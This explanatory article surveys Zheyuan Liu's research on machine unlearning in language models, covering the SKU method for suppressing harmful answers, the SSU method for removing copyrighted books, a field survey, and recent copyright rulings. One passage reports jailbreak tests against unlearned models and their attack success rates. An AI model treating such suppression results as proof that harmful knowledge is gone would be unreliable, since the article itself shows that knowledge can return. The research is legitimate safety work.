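# Zheyuan Liu's work on machine unlearning for generative AI and copyright

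## Early work and the removal of harmful knowledge, 2023 to early 2024

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses the influence of chosen data, or stops producing chosen content, without fully retraining it. Early research was driven by privacy law and used fairly small models. From 2023 it spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which absorb private details, copyrighted books and advice on committing crimes from the same text they learn grammar from. The work of Zheyuan Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has followed this shift. Liu worked on an early method for classifiers and then one for harmful answers, contributed to one for copyrighted books, and surveyed the field before working on models that read images as well as text.

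Liu earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and applied mathematics from Brandeis University in 2023 and began a doctorate at Notre Dame that autumn under Meng Jiang, whose fields, according to the university, are data mining, machine learning and natural language processing. According to Liu's CV, Liu interned at Amazon in the summer of 2024, working on reducing bias in language models by unlearning. Liu's web page also lists a second internship from May 2025 and a newer interest in the safety of AI agents. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how safely models handle longer conversations about images, still listed Notre Dame as Liu's affiliation in January 2026, and the ACL Anthology's page for *Zheyuan Liu* includes more work with Jiang from the same year. Several other computer scientists publish under this name; the bibliography dblp lists the Notre Dame one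 as number 0011.

### Why anyone wants a model to forget

European privacy law gives people a right to demand the deletion of their data. A model has no separate record of each document that a company could delete, as it could from a database. During training, each document slightly shifts many of the model's millions or billions of weights, the numbers with which it computes, and other documents shift the same weights. In the introduction *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Ken Liu (2024), a Stanford researcher who shares Zheyuan Liu's surname, separates two motives for removing material from a model. An owner may want private or copyrighted data back, or the developer may want to correct the model because it learned something toxic, dangerous or out of date. An owner may need proof that the data is gone, which is hard to provide, while for a correction it may be enough that the model behaves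 safely in tests. The harmful knowledge that Zheyuan Liu set out to remove falls under correction, so a looser standard of success is defensible.

The obvious remedy is to train again without the offending data. The forget set is the data the model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. Exact unlearning achieves the ideal result, a model equivalent to one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into, for example, ten parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of the ten. This approach doesn't suit large language models, because much of their ability comes from learning from all the data together. Approximate unlearning aims only to come close to the retrained model, so it can trade some of one desirable quality for more of another.

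Liu's first unlearning paper, written before the move to Notre Dame, was about that trade-off. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treated privacy, accuracy and running time as competing goals. Its method gave the user a separate control for each pair of goals and had the best privacy of the methods compared in 10 of 12 experiments.

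For language models, the simplest approximate method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training uses gradient descent. For each piece of text, the training program calculates which way each weight would have to move for the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) slightly better, and moves it a small step that way. Gradient ascent takes the step in the opposite direction on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, because the probability that the model gives to a passage can keep falling towards zero. The model also uses the same weights for grammar, arithmetic and everything else, so changing them can damage those abilities.

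The damage can be measured by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to stop it writing toxic comments. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to zero, but perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Gradient ascent also did badly in a more recent test on hazardous biology in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), scoring zero for both readability and logic, compared with 5.53 and 3.64 for the untouched model.

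### Subtracting what a model has learned

Liu built on a different method, developed by Ilharco and colleagues. It starts with fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. They called the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning a task vector. Adding this vector to the original weights produces the fine-tuned model, while subtracting it moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

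In a model with a single weight, fine-tuning on harmful text might change that weight from 2.0 to 2.3. The task vector is the difference, 0.3, and subtracting it from the original 2.0 gives a new weight of 1.7. The method trains the model to be harmful and then applies the opposite change to the original weight, so it never trains the model to be harmless. A real model has billions of weights, and the same subtraction applies to each. Ilharco and colleagues also multiplied the vector by a scaling factor, chosen on separate test data. With a factor of one half, the weight in the example would be 1.85.

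This worked well with GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on comments that readers had rated highly toxic, which raised its toxic output to 57%, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic output dropped to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the drop depended on the vector's direction rather than on simply disturbing the model.

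### Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), which keeps the subtraction of a task vector but changes what comes before it. The paper appeared in February 2024 and was published in the Findings of the ACL conference that August. Liu and colleagues first criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making a chatbot behave, in which people rate answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. This requires a great deal of computing and passes the raters' mistakes on to the model. Gradient ascent requires less computing but damages the model, and they found that subtracting a plain task vector leaves much of the harm in place.

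Liu and colleagues' forget set consists of harmful questions paired with harmful answers, which need not have been in the model's training data. They acknowledge this, since nobody can collect every dangerous passage from a web-sized corpus. This stretches the meaning of "unlearning". Both exact and approximate unlearning are normally judged against a retrained model, but retraining is too expensive here, so success has to mean that the model stops giving a type of answer, including to questions outside the forget set.

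SKU first deliberately makes the model worse by training it on three objectives at once. The guided distortion module uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to predict the harmful answer to each harmful question. The random disassociation module pairs the same questions with harmful answers drawn at random from other questions, so a question about wrecking a neighbour's lawn might come with instructions for robbing a bank. The rationale is that harm takes many forms, so a vector from a model that has learned only one fixed answer to each question will remove too little harmful knowledge.

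The preservation divergence module works on normal questions instead. At each step it compares the probabilities that the model in training gives to the next token with those of the original model, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It then pushes the two apart. Liu and colleagues expected the later subtraction to reverse this push as well, and so to protect normal answers. (The signs printed in their equations would, taken together, pull the two models towards each other, but their explanation in the text is clear about the intent.)

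A single update combines the three objectives, each with its own strength. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the strengths were 2.5 for guided distortion, 1 for random disassociation and 0.5 for preservation divergence, and training ran for at most 1,000 steps of two examples each. This produces a deliberately bad model. The second stage subtracts the original weights from the bad model's weights to get the vector, then subtracts that vector from the original weights. The published formula has no scaling factor, so the final model is exactly as far from the original as the bad model is, in the opposite direction.

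Later work gives some support to SKU's approach of training a model to be harmful in order to make it harmless. *RepSelect* (2026), another unlearning method, also draws out the unwanted behaviour before removing it. Leaving this step out reduced forgetting by 14% to 66% on tests of flattery, cruelty to animals and knowledge of real people. It did not reduce forgetting of hazardous science, because the model showed that knowledge without the step. Behaviour that earlier safety training has suppressed leaves little trace for an unlearning method to target. It is less clear how far this applies to SKU, since its test models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful questions before SKU was applied.

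### Why a reversed weight need not mean a reversed behaviour

The subtraction assumes that a model's output changes linearly with its weights, so that reversing a step that made the model more harmful would make it less harmful. This assumption is not visible in the one-weight example, and it does not hold for neural networks. If an output depended on the square of the weight's distance from 2.0, moving the weight to 1.7 would change the output by the same amount and in the same direction as moving it to 2.3, so subtraction would not reverse the change.

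SKU's third objective has this problem. Divergence from the original model is zero at the original weights and cannot be negative, so changing the weights in either direction increases it, by about the same amount for small steps. If training pushes a model away from the original on normal questions, applying the opposite weight change to the original should produce a model about as far away. If the module helps, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because the push made the bad model's normal answers clumsier and the reverse push made them smoother.

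Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied when subtraction works, using models that match images with text. They found that it needs a property they named weight disentanglement, meaning that the direction learned for one task should change the model's output only on that task's inputs. Their models had this property close to the original weights and lost it further out. They also ruled out the simplest explanation for why subtraction works, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model behaves as if it were linear. When they altered the models so that output did depend linearly on the weights, subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 7.9%, against 18.0% for the ordinary version of the same model, with no extra loss on other images.

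Overlap between tasks is the harder problem for SKU. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to tell odd from even digits in two sets of coloured images, and varied how the colours in the two sets were related. When the sets were unrelated, subtraction reduced accuracy on the second to 50%, the level of random guessing, and left accuracy on the first at 95%. When the same colour hints helped in both sets, it was best to subtract nothing. They also proved, for a simplified one-layer network, that subtraction succeeds when tasks are unrelated or opposed.

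Harmful and harmless answers both need spelling, grammar, chemistry and an understanding of the question, so a vector from fine-tuning on harmful answers will encode some of each. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, a plain task vector could not reduce toxic text without harming other abilities, because part of the vector was common to many tasks. Liu and colleagues had encountered the same problem in the same model nearly two years earlier, and their random disassociation module was in effect a response to it.

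### What the tests measured

They tested SKU on three Meta models: OPT-2.7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. The harmful questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of question–answer pairs with safety labels, and the normal ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored the models on 100 harmful questions from the unlearning data, 100 unseen harmful questions and 100 normal ones.

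OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the answers as harmful or harmless, using 21 labelled examples as a guide. An answer counted as harmful if it gave dangerous advice, even on a different subject from the question, or contained offensive words amid nonsense. Refusals, blanks, irrelevant remarks such as one about the colour of the sky, and random text without offensive words all counted as harmless. A broken model can therefore get a nearly perfect score, so the harmful rate means little unless the quality of the text is also checked.

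These are the results for LLaMA2-7B. The similarity column gives BLEURT scores, a trained measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Here the scores compare the changed model's answers to normal questions with the original model's answers, and a higher score means the answers are closer.

| Method | Harmful answers, known questions | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity, normal questions | Similarity to original answers |
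|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless answers | 52% | 51% | 15.78 | -0.852 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | -1.341 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | -2.115 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | -1.211 |

SKU's drop from 57% to 3% is large, and it carries over to questions outside the forget set. OPT-2.7B fell from 54% to 3% and LLaMA2-13B from 55.5% to 3%, and both scored 4% on new questions. Differences of a few points mean little, because with 100 questions a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 8% could easily produce a score of 3%. The plain task vector's 35% is too far from SKU's 3% to raise the same doubt. Gradient ascent beat SKU by only one answer on the known questions, and its text is unusable, with a perplexity above 1,000.

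Most of the gain comes from the mismatched answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the random disassociation module, which supplies them, the harmful rate in LLaMA2-7B rose from 3% to 28.5%, close to that of the plain task vector. In the 13B model it rose to 34.5%. Removing the preservation divergence module had a much smaller effect. The harmful rate rose to 5.5%, and perplexity on normal questions was 30.45.

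All these scores are based on the models' answers, so they cannot show whether harmful knowledge was removed from the weights or only suppressed under the prompts tried. Liu and colleagues write of eliminating and erasing this knowledge, which their experiment cannot establish. Researchers later studied whether such knowledge returns after further training.

The claim that SKU preserves the model's usefulness is weaker than the claim about harm. Liu and colleagues write at one point that SKU keeps a better perplexity than the original LLaMA2-7B, but by their own figures it worsened from 19.84 to 24.86. For OPT-2.7B, it improved from 31.51 to 25.46. The rise for LLaMA2-7B is modest, and very small compared with the rise under gradient ascent. But they calculated perplexity by having GPT-2 score the answers, so the figure reflects how ordinary the wording is, and a fluent but false answer scores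 well.

The similarity scores are more troubling. The drop from 0.850 to -1.211 means that answers to normal questions no longer resemble the original model's. Some of that drop is harmless, since plain fine-tuning on safe answers, which is not considered destructive, already lowers the score to -0.852. Still, SKU's score is closer to the plain task vector's than to fine-tuning's. The experiment included no test of factual knowledge or reasoning, which might have shown whether the new answers were still good. These results support the claim that SKU produces fluent text with a fraction of the harm, but not that it preserves utility.

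### Direct questions and jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues acknowledged other limitations. SKU was not the best method on every measure, and an ideal method would reach 0% harm while matching the quality of a fine-tuned model. They had not tested SKU on deletion requests under privacy law. They had also asked only direct questions, so its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) was unknown.

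Two years later, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) addressed the last point in *Exclusive Unlearning*, which proposed a rival method. They adapted SKU to four newer models from the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families, using 40,000 harmful examples and a set of medical data to retain, then attacked the resulting models with 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt. The attacks succeeded about 6 to 12% of the time, compared with 10 to 52% for the models without unlearning. SKU was never the strongest defence in this medical test, but its results varied least between models among the older methods. Eraser, a method built to withstand jailbreaks, let through less than 1% of attacks on one model and up to 45% on another.

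The subtraction therefore works, in part, against attacks that were not in its training data. The comparison with 2024 is loose because the starting models had already had safety training. SKU also made the models less useful again. When summarising patients' questions, they scored roughly half or less of what the same models scored after fine-tuning on the medical data alone. Sasaki and colleagues' own method kept jailbreaks at 0.3% or below and preserved most of the summarising skill, but it makes the model forget everything outside the chosen field, so it is unsuitable for a general chatbot.

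## Removing copyrighted books from language models, June 2024 to 2026

With SKU, Liu and colleagues tried to stop a whole type of answer. Copyright requests are narrower, because each owner wants one particular work removed from the model, and they arrive at different times. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Guangyao Dou of the University of Pennsylvania, the second author of the SKU paper, led the work, with Liu as second author. The paper first appeared in June 2024 and was revised in February 2025. It introduced Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), a method for sequential unlearning, or handling removal requests one after another on the same model.

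### The legal premise and later court rulings

Dou and colleagues saw copyright issues at two points, when a developer copies works to train a model and when the model produces text. They thought the copying was arguably fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of a work without its owner's consent, but noted that no court had tested this. Text substantially similar to a work was more likely to infringe, and a court that found infringement might order the developer to remove the work from the model. Retraining without one book would cost far too much, so they reasoned that the court might accept a cheaper way of removing it.

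American courts have since begun to rule on training. In June 2025 a federal judge held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt reported in *Judge Alsup* (2025). The same month, another judge found for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a case over thirteen authors' books, though PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the record held no evidence of market harm. But in the first appeal, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. That decision may not apply to chatbots because, as Jahner pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), Ross's tool did not generate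 text and competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own product. Dou and colleagues open their paper with the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. It belongs to a group of cases in which the parties were still arguing about fair use in October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance (2026), which sides with the copyright owners, filed a brief.

European courts have looked more closely at what a model contains. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that memorising song lyrics in a model is itself reproduction, and that the legal exception for text and data mining does not cover training the model (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). The model had produced the lyrics in response to prompts as simple as a request for the text of a named song, according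 to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Days earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court had rejected a similar argument about an image generator, on the ground that its weights do not store the works. Norton Rose Fulbright contrasts the two rulings in *A landmark decision in Munich*.

None of these courts is known to have ordered unlearning. The Munich court granted an injunction against OpenAI and ordered it to disclose information, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. In July 2026 the court barred the AI music company Suno from copying certain songs or training on them without consent. Neither ruling was final at that point, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). Copyright law already lets courts order the destruction of infringing material, a harsher remedy than making a model unlearn one book.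 Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that a court could order a model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs.

### How SSU works

Like SKU, SSU subtracts a task vector and uses mismatched answers. It drops the module SKU used to protect normal answers and instead limits which weights can change.

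The method cuts the book into passages of 200 tokens, using the first 100 tokens of each as a prompt and the next 100 as the correct continuation. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to continue each prompt as the book does. A second objective also trains it on wrong continuations taken from elsewhere in the book. Dou and colleagues wanted this noise to keep the vector from fitting the exact passages too closely. They gave the correct continuations a weight of 1 and the mismatched ones a weight of 0.5.

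During this fine-tuning, SSU changes only some of the weights. At each update, it calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the two objectives. If the size of the gradient is below a threshold, set one standard deviation from the average, SSU leaves the weight unchanged. Weights that matter little for this book therefore keep their old values, and the later subtraction does not change them.

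The last step is the subtraction. If θₜ₋₁ stands for the weights after the previous removals and φₜ for the weights after fine-tuning on the new book, the new model is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (φₜ − θₜ₋₁).

For the first book, θ₀ is the original model and the formula is the same as SKU's. For the second book, the procedure starts again from θ₁. In the one-weight example, removing the first book moved the weight from 2.0 to 1.7. If fine-tuning on a second book raises it from 1.7 to 1.8, subtraction takes it to 1.6. Each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have altered, so damage can build up until the model suddenly loses its general language ability, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. The threshold is meant to slow this buildup. If the second book's gradient for the example weight is small, the weight stays at 1.7.

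### The experiment with ten books

Dou and colleagues used ten books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as stand-ins for copyrighted ones. They included *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and some lesser-known titles. The team first fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and Mistral-7B, a French model of similar size, on all ten books for one pass. These fine-tuned models are the baselines in the results. The team then removed the books one at a time, all ten from Llama and the first six from Mistral. The experiment therefore partly tests whether SSU can undo recent fine-tuning, which may be easier than undoing what a model learned in its original training.

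To see how much of a book the model could reproduce, they gave it 100 tokens from the book and compared its continuation with the original using ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap. ROUGE-1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the original with the share of the original's words that appear in the model's text, and a perfect copy scores 1. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

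These are the ROUGE-1 and ability scores for Llama after the tenth book. The unrelated passages come from 100 other Gutenberg books that the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Tenth book | Nine earlier books | Unrelated books | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.2667 | 0.2602 | 0.2349 | 0.6618 | 8.18 |
| Instruction not to copy | 0.2605 | 0.2597 | 0.2376 | 0.6635 | 8.33 |
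| Decoding filter | 0.2596 | 0.2672 | 0.2383 | 0.6617 | 8.25 |
| SSU | 0.2481 | 0.2541 | 0.2333 | 0.6023 | 8.02 |
| NPO | 0.2583 | 0.2602 | 0.2306 | 0.5477 | 8.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.2542 | 0.2601 | 0.2365 | 0.6079 | 4.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2559 | 0.2491 | 0.2289 | 0.2004 | 7.43 |
| Plain task vector | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 3.92 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat the book as an answer to avoid. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on other books to protect the model's general ability. The decoding filter blocks any word that would complete a sequence copied from the books, without changing the model's weights.

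SSU performed best overall on Llama. Plain subtraction had made the model unusable by the ninth book, gradient ascent lowered its MMLU score below chance, and gradient difference ruined its ability to hold a conversation. NPO left the model usable, but the model forgot less than with SSU and lost more of its general ability. Tests with each part of SSU removed suggest that both have an effect. Without the limit on weight changes, the model forgot more but its general ability fell faster, and without the mismatched continuations it forgot less.

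Removing ten books with SSU still lowered Llama's MMLU score by about six points. The score fell by about two points over the first five books and four over the next five, even though Dou and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a tenth after the fifth. A developer facing claims over thousands of books could not keep removing them this way for long.

Mistral kept its general ability better, with MMLU falling only from 0.6070 to 0.5982 after six books, but its forgetting was hardly selective. Overlap with the sixth book fell by 6.5%, from 0.2694 to 0.2519, and overlap with unrelated books fell by almost as much, from 0.2456 to 0.2304. Only the five earlier books showed a clearly larger drop, of about 12%. NPO barely changed overlap with either the sixth book or the unrelated books.

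### How much text there was to remove

The more basic problem is that the model copied little to begin with. In Llama's first step, overlap with the Sherlock Holmes book was 0.2724 before unlearning and 0.2523 after SSU, while overlap with unrelated books was 0.2349 before unlearning. Most of the starting score is probably ordinary overlap, since any two pieces of English prose share words like "the" and "and". Dou and colleagues do not make this calculation, but the score for unrelated books can serve as a rough baseline for texts the model has no special knowledge of. The Sherlock Holmes book starts 0.0375 above that baseline, and SSU removes 0.0201, or just over half of the difference. The baseline is imperfect because books differ in vocabulary and style.

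The drop is probably real, because overlap fell for all ten books, by 0.010 to 0.023. But some changes that SSU was not meant to cause were not much smaller. After SSU was applied to the fourth book, Llama's overlap with unrelated books rose from 0.2349 to 0.2417, about two-thirds the size of the drop for that book. Dou and colleagues suggest that unlearning redistributed knowledge within the model, but noise seems at least as likely.

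The starting average of 0.2724 could also include a few passages that the model copied exactly. If every other passage scored at the level of unrelated books, perfect copies of one passage in twenty would be enough to produce that average. So there may have been some verbatim text, but not much. The decoding filter's weak results also suggest this, since a filter that blocks copied sequences has little effect if the model rarely produces them. Dou and colleagues instead interpret those results as a failure of the filter.

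Cooper and colleagues have since measured memorisation in real books much more precisely. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 as a prompt, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, they ran Llama models on books published after the models' training and found nothing above the threshold except copyright notices and popular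 quotations.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the model that Dou and colleagues used. Its memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", it could write out nearly the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. On average it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, so the usual averages would not have shown how much of some books it had memorised.

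The 8-billion-parameter version memorised far less, which fits the low overlap in Dou and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, because Cooper and colleagues studied models that simply continue a text and Dou and colleagues studied chatbots, but it suggests that SSU was tested on an easy case. These results don't show whether SSU would work on a model that has memorised a whole book, where an owner has the strongest claim. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the memorised share that Cooper and colleagues found in the 70B model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Dou and colleagues used only 100 tokens, so longer prompts might have brought out more of the books they tested, both before and after SSU.

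### Books that return, and other limits

Dou and colleagues also checked each removed book again after later removals and found that some had partly come back. The effect was clearest with NPO. Llama's overlap with the first book rose again at the ninth step, and Mistral's rose steadily. SSU showed some of the same recovery. Dou and colleagues connect it with an earlier finding by Łucki and colleagues that fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Every new request in sequential unlearning involves such fine-tuning, since one owner's book is unrelated to the next owner's. A developer would have to retest all the earlier books after each removal, and perhaps remove some of them again.

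Liu and coauthors acknowledge that a low word-overlap score can give false reassurance, because a model might still hold a passage or reproduce it in slightly different words. They also accept that SSU weakens a model's reasoning and conversation, and they conclude that unlearning isn't enough by itself. One addition they propose is a search engine that compares a model's output with its training data and has the model rewrite any copied passage. This would deal with copying as it happens, without changing the weights.

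### Removing data and preventing similar outputs

In December 2024, between the two versions of Dou and colleagues' paper, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers challenged the assumptions behind such work in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues). They argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims, removal and suppression, and that achieving one does not guarantee achieving the other. Removal means that the data no longer influences the weights, which for a generative model generally requires training a new model without that data. Suppression means that the model becomes less likely to produce certain outputs.

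A suppressed book may still be in the weights, and another prompt may bring it out. A model can also reproduce parts of a work that was left out of its training data, if other sources contain them. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs with the character in them. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, had memorised famous quotations that appear in one such book, most likely from other sources. Retraining a model without a popular novel would still leave all the quotations from fan sites and reviews in its training data.

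Bogen and colleagues point out that copyright makes unlearning harder because courts decide case by case whether two works are substantially similar, and no formula captures their judgement. A parody may copy lawfully where a plain reproduction may not, and an unlearning algorithm can't tell them apart. This counts against Dou and colleagues' interpretation of lower word overlap as a sign that the output is more "transformative", a legal term for a use that gives the original a new purpose or character. Garbled text also has low overlap, and so does a close paraphrase of the plot and characters, which might still infringe.

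By Bogen and colleagues' definitions, SSU is a suppression method. It changes the weights but doesn't guarantee that the book's influence is gone, and Dou and colleagues measured only outputs. Bogen and colleagues say judges might accept suppression if the test results were convincing. If the complaint is that a chatbot prints pages of a novel, making this rare may satisfy the court. Under the Munich ruling, however, the memorised text in the model is already a copy, so a model that stops outputting it could still infringe. The copyright owner would struggle to prove the infringement, since GEMA's own evidence was text that the model produced in answer to simple questions. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded one million times.

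Dou and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In the limitations section of the revised version, they cite Bogen and colleagues and concede that current methods may only obscure data without truly unlearning it. However, the main text still defines unlearning as making a model behave as if it had never seen the data, and describes subtracting a task vector as a way to erase the book from the model.

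## The July 2024 survey and its classification of methods

Whether SKU and SSU succeeded depends on what unlearning is supposed to achieve in a model that writes text. In *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) proposed three goals for unlearning and sorted the existing methods for text and image models by how they work. They posted the survey as a preprint on 30 July 2024, a month after the first version of the SSU paper. No journal appears to have published it since, and the journal details on its first page, dated 2018, are left over from a publisher's template.

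### Unwanted outputs as the forget set

In older research the model was usually a classifier, and the forget set was a list of training examples, each an input with its label. Liu and colleagues consider a language model trained on bank records. It might reveal a customer's income when asked about that customer by name, but also when asked for any customer's income. Breaking the link between one question and its answer would not stop other questions from producing that answer. They therefore define the forget set as a set of unwanted outputs, whatever prompt produces them, which may be private facts, harmful advice, biased remarks or copyrighted text. Like SKU's harmful answers, these outputs need not come from the training data, so a developer can collect them easily.

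The three goals are accuracy, generalizability and locality. Let g be the original model, g′ the unlearned model and x a prompt. S is the set of unwanted outputs used in unlearning, U is a set of related unwanted outputs left out of it, and R is the retain set. The expression I[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ I[g′(x) ≠ y for every x], summed over the outputs y in S

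Generalizability = (1/|U|) × Σ I[g′(x) ≠ y for every x], summed over the outputs y in U

Locality = (1/|R|) × Σ I[g′(x) = g(x)], summed over the prompts x in R

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Accuracy" here means the share of unwanted outputs that no prompt can bring out.

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn 100 passages. A tester asks for each one directly, and 10 appear, so the measured accuracy is 0.9. The tester then rephrases the requests to the same model and gets 10 more passages, which lowers the accuracy to 0.8. Further prompts can lower the score but never raise it, because a passage that has appeared once counts as a failure. Any finite test therefore gives an upper bound on accuracy and generalizability.

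No working language model could meet the condition if it is taken literally. A user can paste in an unwanted sentence and ask the model to repeat it, and a model that could never do so would have lost the ability to copy text. Models also usually generate words partly at random and give every possible sentence some probability, however small. A usable version would have to exclude prompts that contain the answer and set a probability threshold.

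In another respect, the measure is lenient. Liu and colleagues note that the original model may never have produced some of the unwanted outputs, yet their absence still counts as a success. The original model probably never produced most of the passages in the SSU experiment, so a high accuracy there would have meant little without that model's score for comparison. A close paraphrase also counts as a success under the formula, as it could under the word-overlap scores used for SSU.

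Locality measures how closely the unlearned model's answers match the original's, whether or not they are correct. If the original model gets a date wrong, the unlearned one should give the same wrong date. Exact agreement is again impractical for long answers, so researchers use substitute measures. When Liu and colleagues compared SKU with three other methods on LLaMA2-7B, they measured accuracy and generalizability by the share of safe answers, and locality with the MMLU exam.

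### Methods that change the weights

Liu and colleagues divide the methods into two categories. Parameter optimization changes a model's weights or adds new ones, while in-context unlearning leaves the weights as they are. The first category is much larger, and they split it into seven types.

Gradient-based methods with reversed loss start from gradient ascent, and the most important refinement of it is negative preference optimization (NPO), one of SSU's rivals in the test with ten books. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from direct preference optimization, a way of training a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half. If p is the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted text and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, training minimizes the average over the forget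 set of

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

NPO's advantage over gradient ascent is the size of its steps. Differentiating the formula shows that each NPO update is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio p/p₀. With β set to 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, about 0.67 once the probability has halved, and about 0.02 once it has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. A text the model has already lost therefore barely changes the weights, whereas gradient ascent keeps applying the full update. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

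Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards catastrophic collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They also tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then has to unlearn some of them. Earlier methods struggled to remove even 10% of the authors, while NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, gave reasonable results at 50% and above. NPO can still damage a model, as it did in the ten-book test, where Llama lost general ability.

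Some gradient-based methods don't reverse the loss, but use ordinary training to teach the model a harmless substitute. To remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich replaced the books' distinctive expressions with common ones and fine-tuned the model on the altered text. Similar methods train an image generator to draw a neutral concept when the prompt names the unwanted one.

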